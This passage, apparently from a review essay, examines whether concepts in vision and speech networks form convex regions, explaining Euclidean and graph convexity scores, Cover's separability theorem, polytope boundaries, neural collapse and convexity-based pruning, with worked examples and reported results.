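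Both cases depend on the choice of space. If the dimension is the number of generations between two people, regardless of direction, grandparents and grandchildren are both two steps away, and the region is convex. Introducing this dimension only to save the criterion is like using a grue-bleen axis to make "grue" convex. The dimension would be justified if Northern Paiute speakers independently judged the two relationships to be alike. To test the prediction, we therefore have to establish the space from similarity judgements before checking whether the concept is convex in it.

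### Is convexity enough?

Even if all natural concepts are convex, many convex regions are not natural concepts, as the shifted colour systems show. Douven and Gärdenfors therefore propose design principles, based on how an engineer would design a good system of concepts for a creature with limited memory. The system shouldn't overload memory, and its concepts should be informative, covering the domain well and roughly equally. Each concept should have a prototype that represents all its instances well. The prototypes of different concepts should be easy to tell apart, and the system should be learnable, ideally from a few instances.

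Some of these principles conflict. A separate word for each of the 330 chips would be very informative but hard to remember, while two words would be easy to remember but uninformative. Douven and Gärdenfors look for a balance in which the instances of a concept are as similar as possible to each other and as different as possible from the instances of other concepts. This is close to the standard that Regier and his colleagues used for colour. It also helps to explain why "dog" is such a useful concept, since animals in general have too little in common and dachshunds are too much like other dogs.

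Imel and Zaslavsky say that Douven and Gärdenfors showed that good designs in this sense divide colour space into convex regions. On this account, a concept is natural because it belongs to a well-designed system, and convexity is a by-product. Whether "red" is natural then depends partly on what the other colour words are, so nobody could tell by examining the region for "red" alone. The poor results for eleven colours suggest that the list of principles, or the way of combining them, is incomplete.

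Douven and Gärdenfors work mainly with colour, which is a single domain. Philosophers have proposed further conditions for concepts like "strawberry" that span several domains. One is that a concept's features shouldn't depend on an absolute date or place unless the concept is about a particular time or place. Age can be a feature of "child", and year of birth can be a feature of "millennial". This condition excludes "grue" without appealing to convexity, because the colour of "grue" changes on a fixed date. It doesn't exclude "green or orange", which doesn't involve a date.

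Another condition is that features should be characteristic of the concept, meaning that most instances have the feature and most things with the feature are instances. The shape of a strawberry meets both requirements, but its colour meets only the first, because many other things are red. This condition can be used to decide which domains matter without relying on convexity. White isn't characteristic of swans, since many other birds are white and some swans are black, but a swan's shape may well be. Gärdenfors' answer about swans would then rest on a checkable fact about birds.

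A natural concept should also capture properties that occur together in the world. Many berries are red and sweet, but few are green and sweet. If we plot berries by colour and taste, they form dense clusters, and a useful boundary runs through the sparse area between clusters. This condition can support convexity. If the instances of a concept follow a bell-shaped distribution, the region where they are most common is an ellipse, which is convex under Euclidean distance even when it is tilted because the properties are correlated. If the instances lie along a curve instead, as the sizes and weights of apples do, a region that follows them closely won't be convex.

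## How convexity is measured inside a network

To measure convexity inside a network, a researcher must choose which layer to examine, how to measure distance, and how to decide which points belong to the concept. Gärdenfors' theory leaves these choices open, and each can change the result.

Tětková and colleagues score each layer separately because a class may be convex in one layer and not in another. Data2vec-base cuts an image into patches and computes 768 numbers for each patch. The researchers average these numbers over the patches, so each image becomes a single point. Averaging discards much of the information about where things are in the image.

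The distance between two images' activations can be measured in a straight line or along a path that stays close to the activations of real images. Tětková and colleagues use both measures, because they think each might matter for how a network generalizes.

Membership in a concept can be decided by the dataset's labels (data labels) or by the model's predictions (model labels). Data2vec-base has no classes of its own until it is fine-tuned, meaning that the whole network is trained further to name ImageNet's classes. To get model labels before fine-tuning, Tětková and colleagues trained a single linear layer on top of the last hidden layer, without changing the rest of the network, and used this classifier's answers as labels in every layer. These answers matched the data labels for only 46.8% of the test photographs. *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* (2024) uses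 data labels instead.

Suppose a network mistakes every wolf for a husky. Its decision region for "husky" may still be convex, so a score from model labels can be high even though the network has the class badly wrong. With data labels, the wolves scattered among the huskies would lower the score for "husky", so that score depends on the network's accuracy as well as the region's shape.

### Straight lines, geodesics and graphs

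Euclidean convexity is convexity along straight lines. The points on the line between x and y have the form

z(t) = t·x + (1 − t)·y

where t goes from 0 (at y) to 1 (at x).

The activations of real images may lie on a manifold, a possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional example. A straight line from Madrid to New York runs underground, and the shortest route along the surface is called a geodesic. A region of a manifold is geodesically convex if any two of its points are joined by at least one geodesic that stays inside it. The Arctic is geodesically convex, but a narrow band along the 40th parallel is not, because Madrid and New York both lie close to that parallel and the shortest route between them curves several degrees to the north. The condition is "at least one" because two points can be joined by several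 geodesics. For example, every meridian is a shortest route from pole to pole.

Researchers have no formula for the manifold on which a network's activations lie, only a sample of points, so Tětková and colleagues approximate geodesics with a graph, as the older method Isomap does. The graph joins each point to its close neighbours. A small enough piece of a manifold is nearly flat, so the straight-line distance between these neighbours is nearly the same as the distance along the surface, and the shortest path between two points in the graph approximates a geodesic. A set of points is graph convex if every two of its points have at least one shortest path between them that stays within the set.

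A class can be graph convex without being Euclidean convex. If its images form a crescent, the paths between neighbours follow the crescent, but a straight line from tip to tip leaves it. The reverse can happen when a class consists of two clumps and the network also assigns the empty space between them to the class. The region is Euclidean convex, but the chain of neighbours from one clump to the other may run through images of another class that lie off to the side.

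### The Euclidean convexity score

To score a class at a given layer, Tětková and colleagues collect the activations of all the images that the network assigns to the class. They pick random pairs of these activations and place 10 equally spaced points on the straight line between each pair. They then feed each point into the remaining layers and record which class the network predicts. A pair's score is the fraction of its points that the network assigns to the original class, and the class's score is the average over its pairs.

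This procedure requires model labels and a lot of computation. Scoring all 1,225 pairs in each of 1,000 classes of 50 images would take about 12 million passes through the remaining layers for each layer tested, so it helps to sample pairs. The later layers of data2vec-base take the numbers for every patch as input, so the straight lines presumably run between full sets of patch numbers rather than between their averages. If so, the two scores are measured in slightly different spaces.

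The average score doesn't show how a class fails to be convex. Suppose a class consists of two equally large convex clumps, with another class filling most of the gap between them. About half of the pairs join images in the same clump and score 1. If the pairs that cross the gap score 0.4, the class scores 0.7. A single region with a ragged edge could get the same score. The criterion should exclude two-clump concepts such as "green or orange", so it would help to look at the distribution of pair scores as well as their average.

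### The graph convexity score

The graph convexity score uses only real images:

1. Treat every image in the sample, whatever its class, as a node in a graph.
2. Join each node to its 10 nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. The edges work in both directions, and each has a length equal to the distance it covers.
3. Pick two nodes from the same class and find the shortest path between them with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding routes.
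4. Leave out the two endpoints and calculate what share of the other nodes on the path belong to the class. If an edge joins the pair directly, the score is 1. If no path joins them, it is 0.
5. Average over the pairs to score a class, and over the classes to score a layer.

Dorszewski and colleagues also use 10 neighbours and Euclidean distance.

A toy example with one neighbour instead of 10 can be worked out by hand. Suppose cats A, B, C and D are at (0, 0), (10, 0), (27, 0) and (100, 0), and dogs X and Y are at (19, 1) and (110, 1). Joining each animal to its nearest neighbour gives the edges A–B, B–X, X–C and D–Y. The cats form six pairs:

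| Pair of cats | Shortest path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A–B | 1 |
| A and C | A–B–X–C | 1/2, because B is a cat and X is a dog |
| B and C | B–X–C | 0 |
| D and any other cat (three pairs) | none | 0 each |

The scores add up to 1.5, so the average is 0.25. If we join each animal to its two nearest neighbours instead, we add direct edges from B to C and from C to D. Every shortest path between cats then runs only through cats, and the score rises to 1. With so few points, the number of neighbours determines the result.

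### Comparing a score with chance

With random labels and C classes of equal size, each node on a path would have about a 1 in C chance of belonging to the right class, so the average score would be about 1/C. Tětková and colleagues checked this by shuffling the labels in their pretrained networks, and got graph scores of 25.05% with four classes, 9.15% with ten and 0.13% with 1,000. The scores don't match 1/C exactly because direct neighbours always score 1, disconnected pairs always score 0, and the classes differ somewhat in size.

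A raw score of 40% is therefore remarkable with 1,000 classes but less so with four. The *Supplementary Materials* to the journal version of the study correct for this with a normalised score:

normalised score = (score − b) / (1 − b), where b = 1/C

Chance gives 0 and perfect graph convexity gives 1. A raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.2 with four classes and 0.399 with 1,000.

The labels can come from a clustering algorithm instead of people, which is useful because much of what a network learns has no name. In the *Supplementary Materials*, Tětková and colleagues clustered 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes in 24 ways, using between 10 and 100 clusters, and calculated the normalised graph score of each clustering. The scores correlated at 0.91 with a measure of how well the clusters matched ImageNet's classes. This is encouraging, but it compares whole clusterings, so it doesn't show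 that a single convex cluster is likely to match a class that people recognise.

The Euclidean definition of convexity would be useless for evaluating some clustering methods. One of the methods tested, k-means, assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. Its clusters are Voronoi cells, so they are always Euclidean convex, even if their contents have nothing in common. The graph score can still distinguish good k-means clusters from bad ones.

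The graph score also doesn't appear to be a proxy for the number of dimensions a class occupies. Tětková and colleagues used three methods to estimate how many parameters are needed to describe each ImageNet class in data2vec-base, and the correlations between these estimates and graph convexity were all between −0.08 and 0.09.

### What leaves the scores unchanged

Any invertible affine map f preserves Euclidean convexity, because it sends t·x + (1 − t)·y to t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y) and so maps line segments to line segments.

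Tětková and colleagues prove the narrower result that graph convexity is preserved by maps that keep all distances the same, such as rotations, or multiply them all by the same positive number. These maps don't change any point's nearest neighbours or the shortest paths between points.

Stretching a single axis can change the graph score. Suppose two cats are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), a dog is at (2, 1), and each animal is joined to its nearest neighbour. Each cat is about 2.2 units from the dog and 4 from the other cat, so the only path between the cats runs through the dog, and the score is 0. Multiplying the second coordinate by 4 moves the dog to (2, 4), about 4.5 units from each cat. The cats are then each other's nearest neighbours, and the score is 1.

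In a ReLU network, this kind of stretching can happen without any change in behaviour. If we double all the weights that feed into a neuron (along with any constant it adds) and halve all the weights that lead out of it, the neuron's activation doubles, which stretches one axis of the activation space, but the input to every later layer is unchanged. Two networks that give the same answer to every image can therefore have different graph scores, although their Euclidean scores are the same. Dividing each neuron's activations by their spread would remove this ambiguity, but it would also give neurons that hardly vary as much influence as the others.

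Non-linear maps can change either score. For example, the map g(x, y) = (x, y + x²) on the plane is invertible, because subtracting x² recovers the original y, so it loses no information. It turns the half-plane y ≤ 0, which is convex, into the region under a parabola, y ≤ x². That region contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, 1), so it isn't convex. The inverse of g turns this non-convex region back into the convex half-plane.

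The layers of a vision network are non-linear, so training can make a class more or less convex. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can move any finite set of distinct points to any chosen distinct positions. A flexible enough network could therefore cluster an arbitrary class of training images, such as all the photographs taken on a Tuesday. Whether a class is convex depends on the layer and the coordinates used in that layer.

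A suitable choice of axes can make almost any grouping convex, which is the problem of "grue" again. Gärdenfors uses human similarity judgements to fix the axes, whereas a network's axes are fixed by training. They aren't arbitrary for the network's computation, because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums along them, and a weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a straight line. Straight lines therefore have a role in how the network computes, but that doesn't give them a role in how people understand what it computes.

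### Where the Euclidean score cannot fail

As noted earlier, a classifier that picks the class with the largest weighted sum always has convex decision regions in the space just before its final linear layer. To prove it, write the sum for class k and a point z with coordinates z₁, z₂, and so on, as

aₖ(z) = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + … + bₖ

where bₖ is a constant. A function called softmax then turns the sums into probabilities:

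pₖ(z) = exp(aₖ(z)) / [exp(a₁(z)) + exp(a₂(z)) + …]

The denominator is the same for every class, and the exponential function always increases, so the class with the largest sum also has the largest probability.

Suppose the network assigns both x and y to class k. Then aₖ(x) > aⱼ(x) and aₖ(y) > aⱼ(y) for every other class j. Let z = t·x + (1 − t)·y be a point on the line between them. Because the sums are linear,

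aₖ(z) = t·aₖ(x) + (1 − t)·aₖ(y) > t·aⱼ(x) + (1 − t)·aⱼ(y) = aⱼ(z)

So z belongs to class k as well, and the region is convex.

This holds for any classes, even randomly shuffled labels, so evidence has to come from earlier layers. The test can fail there because a deep network can approximate a region of any shape, including one made of separate pieces.

High scores shortly before the final linear layer also deserve caution. In a transformer such as data2vec-base, each layer adds a correction to its input. If the last correction is small, it barely changes the space, so the regions will be nearly convex before it too, for the same reason. One could check how far back this effect reaches by training a classifier on shuffled labels and calculating its Euclidean score in each earlier layer.

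The guarantee does not cover the graph score. In the final layer of a pretrained network for medical images, the graph score was 78.4%, although the Euclidean score was 100%. The guarantee holds for data labels only if the classifier is right about every image.

### Few images in many dimensions

Having hundreds of dimensions makes it easy to separate almost any group of images from the rest. Suppose we colour each corner of a square black or white. There are 16 ways to do this, and in 14 of them a straight line can separate the colours. The two exceptions are those in which opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ. If we lift one corner so that the four points form a triangular pyramid, a plane can separate the colours in all 16 cases.

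The information theorist Thomas Cover published a general formula in 1965. As Prüser, Kondor and Engel (2021), in *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry*, state it, the share of colourings of T points in N dimensions that a plane through the origin can separate is

P(T, N) = [(T−1 choose 0) + (T−1 choose 1) + … + (T−1 choose N−1)] / 2^(T−1)

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. If the plane doesn't have to pass through the origin, we add 1 to the number of dimensions. The square then has T = 4 and N = 3, so the formula gives (1 + 3 + 3)/8, or 14 out of 16.

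The share of colourings that a plane can separate is 1 when T is at most N, and exactly one half when T is 2N. The drop around T = 2N gets sharper as the number of dimensions grows. In an activation space with 768 dimensions, a plane can separate every colouring of 769 points in general position, and half of all colourings of 1,538 such points.

Suppose we train a linear probe on 700 photographs to pick out those taken on a Tuesday. A plane can separate them perfectly from the others, and by the softmax proof, the probe's region for "Tuesday" is convex. That region could contain every Tuesday photograph in the sample and no others, even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. We can check for this by testing the probe on photographs that weren't used to train it. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the probe will do no better than chance.

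With all 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, it is practically impossible to separate a random half from the rest, but a class of 50 is much easier to separate. For random points from a bell-shaped distribution in 768 dimensions, we can find a direction along which all 50 members have the value 1. The other 49,950 points scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so only about four of them would exceed 1, even before we adjust the direction to exclude them.

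Real activations don't spread out evenly in all directions. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extend Cover's theory to data that lie on low-dimensional structures. They split the data into components and find that the threshold at which most colourings become inseparable is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. If one component of the activations spans only 50 dimensions, the threshold is at most 100 points, not about 1,500. A curved component can span many more dimensions than it has, as a one-dimensional wire can bend through three, and this makes the points easier to separate. The number of neurons in a layer therefore overstates how easily the points can be separated, but it's hard to say by how much without measuring how the activations are spread.

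High dimension also undermines a simple test based on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. A plane can separate a new point from the set exactly when the point lies outside the hull, a fact used in *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer* (2020). Fifty photographs span at most 49 dimensions, so in a space of 768 dimensions their hull has no thickness in most directions, and other photographs almost never fall inside it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is useless when dimensions outnumber points.

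Imel and Zaslavsky scored each colour category by counting the colour chips inside its convex hull. In the activation space of data2vec-base, almost any 50 photographs would get a perfect score on that test, whether they all showed dogs or had nothing in common.

Collecting more photographs hardly helps. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. A new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the existing ones only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 768, this number has 113 digits. They also tested a trained vision network, ResNet18, which represents each image with 512 numbers. They picked some of these numbers at random and checked how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was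 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

Researchers disagree about how general this is. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that most test images fall inside the training hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside it even in a learned space of 64 dimensions. The results may differ because some networks squeeze their activations into far fewer dimensions than others. In the analysis by Balestriero and colleagues, whether a test image falls inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, not on the number of neurons. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training images predicted accuracy better than being inside their hull, which is a reason to prefer measures based on neighbours,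 such as the graph score.

The Euclidean score avoids empty hulls by creating points between the photographs' activations, but these points may be unlike any real activation. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles. If two activations are equally far from the average activation, in directions at right angles to each other, their midpoint is only 71% as far from the average. If no photograph produces an activation there, the score partly reflects how the network responds to activations that don't occur in practice.

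### Sample size, neighbours and hubs

The graph score uses only real images, but it depends on having enough of them. If the sample is small, the nearest neighbours are far apart, and the shortest paths make long jumps that may cross gaps in the manifold. If each point has too few neighbours, the graph splits into disconnected parts and many pairs score 0, as in the toy example. If each has too many, the paths take shortcuts and no longer follow the manifold.

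Tětková and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours on 5,000 images from 100 classes in the fine-tuned network, and found negligible differences in the scores. They also tried joining all points within a fixed distance of each other, choosing the distance to give about the same number of edges. This graph was badly disconnected, so its scores were too low. When they left out the disconnected pairs, the scores were close to those from the nearest-neighbour graphs. These tests suggest that the number of neighbours matters little in this network, but they don't show that the sample was large enough.

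Shortest paths in a graph provably approach the true geodesics as the sample grows, provided that the number of neighbours grows with the sample and the density of the points stays within fixed limits. The proof is easiest for graphs with a distance cutoff, which worked worse in practice. The result doesn't establish how close the paths are with 50,000 images in 768 dimensions, so graph convexity is best treated as a rough estimate of geodesic convexity.

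High-dimensional data can also contain hubs, which are points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Shortest paths are likely to pass through hubs, so the labels of a few images could affect the scores of many pairs. To check for this, Tětková and colleagues counted how often each point appeared among the nearest neighbours of others. They measured how skewed the counts were and also calculated the Robin Hood score, which is how much of the total would have to move from points with high counts to points with low counts to make them equal. They found only mild hubness in most of their data and did not correct for it, because the available corrections might introduce biases.

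### Convexity and the polytope lens

Polytopes offer another way, besides convexity, to describe the shape of a network's regions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that each ReLU neuron is either on or off. For a neuron in the first layer, the boundary between on and off is a flat plane. For a neuron in a later layer, it can bend where it meets the boundaries of earlier neurons. These boundaries cut the space into convex pieces called polytopes. Within one polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the network acts as a single affine map.

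Each polytope has a code that lists which neurons are on. The Hamming distance between the codes of two activations is the number of neurons that differ. Dividing it by the Euclidean distance between the activations gives the density of polytope boundaries between them. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Black and colleagues found that boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew towards the output. An untrained network did not have lower density within classes, so the pattern comes from training.

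In a ReLU network, Euclidean convexity can fail only if the straight line between two images of the same class crosses a polytope boundary. If both images lie in the same polytope, the line between them stays in it. The rest of the network is affine there, so the softmax proof applies and the whole line belongs to the class. Most lines cross many boundaries, since the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

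Black and colleagues also found a shell of densely packed boundaries around the origin, the point where all activations are zero. In the examples they plotted, the density peaked about halfway between an image's activation and the origin. A straight line between two activations generally passes closer to the origin than its endpoints do, so it may cross denser boundaries. This could lower the Euclidean score for reasons that have little to do with the class.

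The *Supplementary Materials* compare the polytope lens with the graph score in an invented example. A small network has two inputs and three neurons, whose boundaries divide the plane into seven regions. Both classes in the example are spread out by Hamming distance, which is 3 for "Elephant", the maximum, and 1.8 for "Zebra". But Zebra has a graph score of 1, which means that it is still in one piece. Elephant has a graph score of 0.5, which means that half of the typical path between two elephants lies outside the class. The measures differ because the Hamming distance counts every neuron that switches on or off, even if the switch doesn't affect the class, while the graph score falls only when a path passes through images of another class.

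## What the measurements found in vision networks

Tětková and colleagues found that classes in vision networks are far more convex than expected by chance, and that they become more convex when a network is trained to label them. Networks also tend to label a class more accurately if it was more convex before this training, although the link is weak for photographs. It is less clear whether a high convexity score means that a network has concepts like ours or only that it separates its classes well.

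### Photographs and blood cells

Data2vec-base learned from unlabeled ImageNet photographs by producing the same representation for a partly hidden photograph as for the complete one. Tětková and colleagues scored the convexity of the decision regions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at every stage of the network. They then scored a fine-tuned version, which classifies 83.6% of the test photographs correctly.

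Both scores rose from the early layers to the late ones, and fine-tuning raised them further. Photographs scored lower than other kinds of data, as one would expect given their 1,000 classes. The group found broadly the same pattern in networks for spoken digits, newsgroup posts and recordings of wrist movements.

A second image experiment used 17,092 microscope images of normal blood cells, which pathologists at a Barcelona hospital had sorted into eight types. The network was I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representation of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Tětková and colleagues pretrained it on 80% of the images without labels, then fine-tuned it to name the cell types. These are the results on 1,709 images that they had held back:

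| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Euclidean score, final layer | 100% | 100% |
| Graph score, final layer | 78.4% | 98.9% |
| Graph score with shuffled labels | 12.7% | 12.1% |

Only the graph scores are informative here, because the classifier's design guarantees the Euclidean ones. The graph scores rose fastest in the early layers, which means the network did much of its grouping of the cells well before the final layer.

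Tětková and colleagues suggest that the movement recordings fell short of a perfect graph score in the final layer because their classes lie in separate clumps. For the newsgroup posts, they suggest that closely related topics lie next to each other, so paths pass through the neighbouring topic. Something similar may happen with blood cells. Immature granulocytes, for example, develop into three of the other cell types, and the network may place them close together.

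According to the preprint, the Euclidean and graph scores correlate at 0.57 across classes, both before and after fine-tuning. Each score accounts for about a third of the variance in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32), so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

### Broad categories chosen by people

The rise towards the late layers could partly come from the pretrained network's model labels. The classifier that assigns these labels was trained on the last hidden layer's output, so they suit that layer best. Dorszewski and colleagues avoided this problem by using categories that people had chosen. They took 100 photographs from each of 27 broad categories, such as "animal" and "vehicle", in the THINGS collection and calculated graph scores for three transformer-based vision networks, each in two sizes. ViT had learned from labelled images, while BEiT and data2vec had learned by filling in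 hidden parts of images.

| Network | Last-layer graph score before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| ViT large | 58.7% | 68.3% |
| BEiT base | 20.5% | 64.8% |
| BEiT large | 20.2% | 71.7% |
| data2vec base | 40.2% | 66.3% |
| data2vec large | 57.7% | 71.8% |

Shuffled labels would score about 3.7%. All six networks score well above that even before fine-tuning, so a high score doesn't require a classifier's own labels.

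The increase after fine-tuning is more interesting here than in the 1,000-class experiment because the networks learned to name ImageNet's narrow classes, such as particular breeds of dog, rather than the broad THINGS categories. The THINGS categories still became more convex, by an average of 27 percentage points. Training on narrow classes apparently pulled related ones together, or at least kept unrelated ones from coming between them.

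The pretrained networks' scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off or fell, whereas the fine-tuned networks' scores kept rising. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that a network trained to fill in hidden parts of an image has to return to visual detail in its later layers, so its most abstract representations are in the middle. If so, a researcher who looks only at the last layer could conclude that a network lacks a concept that is quite convex six layers earlier.

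### Predicting accuracy

The main practical claim is that convexity before fine-tuning predicts accuracy after it, where accuracy is the share of a class's images that the fine-tuned network classifies correctly. According to Jensen, the convexity of a pretrained network's concepts can predict how well that network will perform, but the evidence mostly compares classes within a network rather than different networks.

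In the supplement to the published study, Tětková and colleagues report a correlation of 0.265 across the 1,000 ImageNet classes between accuracy and each class's graph score, averaged over all layers of the pretrained network. A straight-line fit on the last layer's scores explains 7.2% of the variance in accuracy. The preprint reported a slightly lower correlation of 0.22 for the graph score, and 0.24 for the Euclidean score.

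With 1,000 classes, a correlation of 0.265 is very unlikely to be due to chance (its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.32). But it is too weak for a class's convexity to predict its accuracy well. If convexity and accuracy both followed bell-shaped distributions, the more convex of two randomly chosen classes would be the more accurate one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

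Noise may hide part of the relationship. With only 50 test photographs per class, a class with a true accuracy of 84% could easily score from 74% to 94%. A curved relationship doesn't seem to account for the weak fit, since a logarithmic curve explained only 4.1% of the variance.

In the supplement, a single fit to all five kinds of data, using 50 of the image classes, explains 26.8% of the variance. This figure overstates the relationship because raw graph scores depend on the number of classes, so pooling the data mixes differences between classes with differences between experiments. Separate fits explain between 0.8% of the variance for spoken digits and 69% for wrist movements, but the movement data have only four classes. The fit for blood cells explains 18%, which could easily happen by chance with eight classes.

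Even for photographs, the correlation doesn't show that convexity helps a network learn. Some classes may be easier because their photographs resemble each other and little else. Such classes would be more convex before fine-tuning and classified more accurately after it, even if convexity contributed nothing. The supplement shows that convexity predicts accuracy better than intrinsic dimension, whose three estimates have correlations with accuracy between 0.015 and 0.083. A harder test would be to compare how well convexity and the linear classifier's accuracy on each class before fine-tuning predict the final accuracy. If the classifier's accuracy predicts it just as well, there is little reason to calculate shortest paths.

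Tětková and colleagues connect the result with Gärdenfors' idea that convex concepts can be learned from a few examples. But the fine-tuned network was trained on more than a thousand labelled photographs of each class. Fine-tuning on five photographs per class would test the idea much more directly, and convexity might well matter more with so few examples.

### Clusters found without labels

If convexity is a mark of good concepts, it should help identify good groupings without labels. The 24 clusterings of ImageNet photographs mentioned earlier provide a test. Tětková and colleagues produced them from the last layer of the pretrained data2vec-base, using four standard clustering methods with different settings.

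They compared each clustering with ImageNet's classes using two measures that correct for chance agreement. Adjusted mutual information measures how much knowing a photograph's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs of photographs that are together in both the clustering and the classes, or apart in both.

They also calculated three standard scores that need no labels. The silhouette score compares a photograph's distance from the rest of its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. The Calinski-Harabasz score compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. The Davies-Bouldin score measures how hard each cluster is to tell from the most similar one, so a low score is good. The correlations across the 24 clusterings were:

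| Score | With graph convexity | With adjusted mutual information | With adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convexity | 1 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Silhouette | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Davies-Bouldin | −0.71 | −0.76 | −0.64 |

Graph convexity does slightly better than the silhouette score on one measure of agreement with ImageNet and slightly worse on the other. We calculated from the published correlations that, with the silhouette score held fixed, graph convexity still correlates at about 0.67 with adjusted mutual information but at only about 0.12 with the Rand index. So graph convexity may pick up something that the silhouette score misses, but that depends on which measure of agreement is used.

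The 24 clusterings also all use the same photographs, so they are not independent experiments. Some had only ten clusters, which can't closely match 100 classes however sensible they are. This alone may explain some of the agreement between the scores. In principle, graph convexity has an advantage for long or curved clusters, which the silhouette score tends to penalise. It would be useful to have people judge which clusters make sense in a case where the two scores disagree.

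### Neural collapse

Fine-tuning may make classes more convex because of neural collapse, a change that often occurs late in the training of a classifier. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of vision network on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and kept training them after they had almost stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer, the activations of each class contracted towards their average. The averages of the different classes moved towards being equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when there are three. The classifier's weights lined up with these averages, and it increasingly picked the class with the nearest average.

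Contraction makes a shortest path less likely to leave a class. Suppose two classes form clusters 2 units across, with a gap of 10 units between them. A path that leaves its class and comes back must cover at least 20 units, so it will be longer than a path through neighbours in the same class. If the clusters are 10 units across and the gap is only 1, the detour can be as short as 2 units, and the shortest path may well include it.

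Picking the nearest average is the nearest-prototype rule, so the classes become Voronoi cells, which are convex. Gärdenfors describes human concepts as arranged this way, but a network can reach the same arrangement just by reducing its training error, even for an arbitrary class such as "taken on a Tuesday". Papyan and colleagues count better interpretability among the benefits of collapse, and collapse does make the last layer's decision rule easy to describe. But someone who knows the rule may still have no idea what the averages stand for.

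Classes also contract before the last layer. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that the spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, shrinks from layer to layer in trained networks. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) found that this relative spread fell with depth in simple networks with six hidden layers, and that it fell at every layer with further training. In the last hidden layer, it fell from 21.3 to 0.034 during training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. This matches the convexity scores, which rise with depth and with fine-tuning.

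Neural collapse can't be the whole explanation. The pretrained data2vec-base scored well above chance, although it had never seen a class label and so had no classes to collapse. Collapse is also incomplete on difficult datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in the results of Papyan and colleagues, the relative spread is around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for ImageNet. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports near-collapse in a small vision transformer, the same general type of network as data2vec-base, but only on handwritten digits.

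*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) also shows, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, that collapse on the training images can fail to extend to new ones. The convexity scores come from images that the networks didn't train on, so they are a stricter test than collapse on the training set.

A milder contraction may still account for much of the increase, because a class can get a high graph score without shrinking to a point, as long as paths through it are shorter than paths around it. One could check this by calculating the relative spread for every class and layer alongside the graph score. If the spread predicts the score almost perfectly, the increase in convexity is mostly a sign that the classes have moved apart.

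Jensen reports a suggestion that engineers might deliberately train networks to form convex regions. The easiest way for a network to do this would be to cluster the training images of each class tightly together. The 2022 study of this clustering, known as neural collapse, found several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new images or new tasks.

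### Convexity depends on the task

The effect of fine-tuning is easier to see in speech networks, because each recording can be classified by word or by speaker. *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* measured how fine-tuning changed the convexity of both kinds of class. When the networks learned to recognise words, the word regions became more convex and the speaker regions became much less convex. When they learned to identify speakers, the opposite happened.

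People easily understand both "the word 'yes'" and "the voice of this speaker", so a low score can simply mean that the network's task doesn't require the concept. A vision network that learns to name objects might similarly lose its convex regions for lighting or background, although people understand those concepts too.

The speech study used this to make networks smaller. The idea is to find the layer at which the relevant classes stop becoming more convex, delete everything after it, and fine-tune what is left. The study applied this to seven pretrained networks:

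| | Word recognition | Speaker identification |
|---|---|---|
| Layers kept in the 12-layer networks | 8 | 2 |
| Layers kept in the 24-layer networks | 15 | 4 |
| Parameters removed | 22% to 32% | 67% to 76% |
| Average change in accuracy | −0.25% | +1.2% |
| Average change in training time | −23% | −48% |
| Average change in running time | −26% | −59% |

The speaker average leaves out one network whose accuracy jumped from 69.6% to 96.4%, probably because the full version had trained badly.

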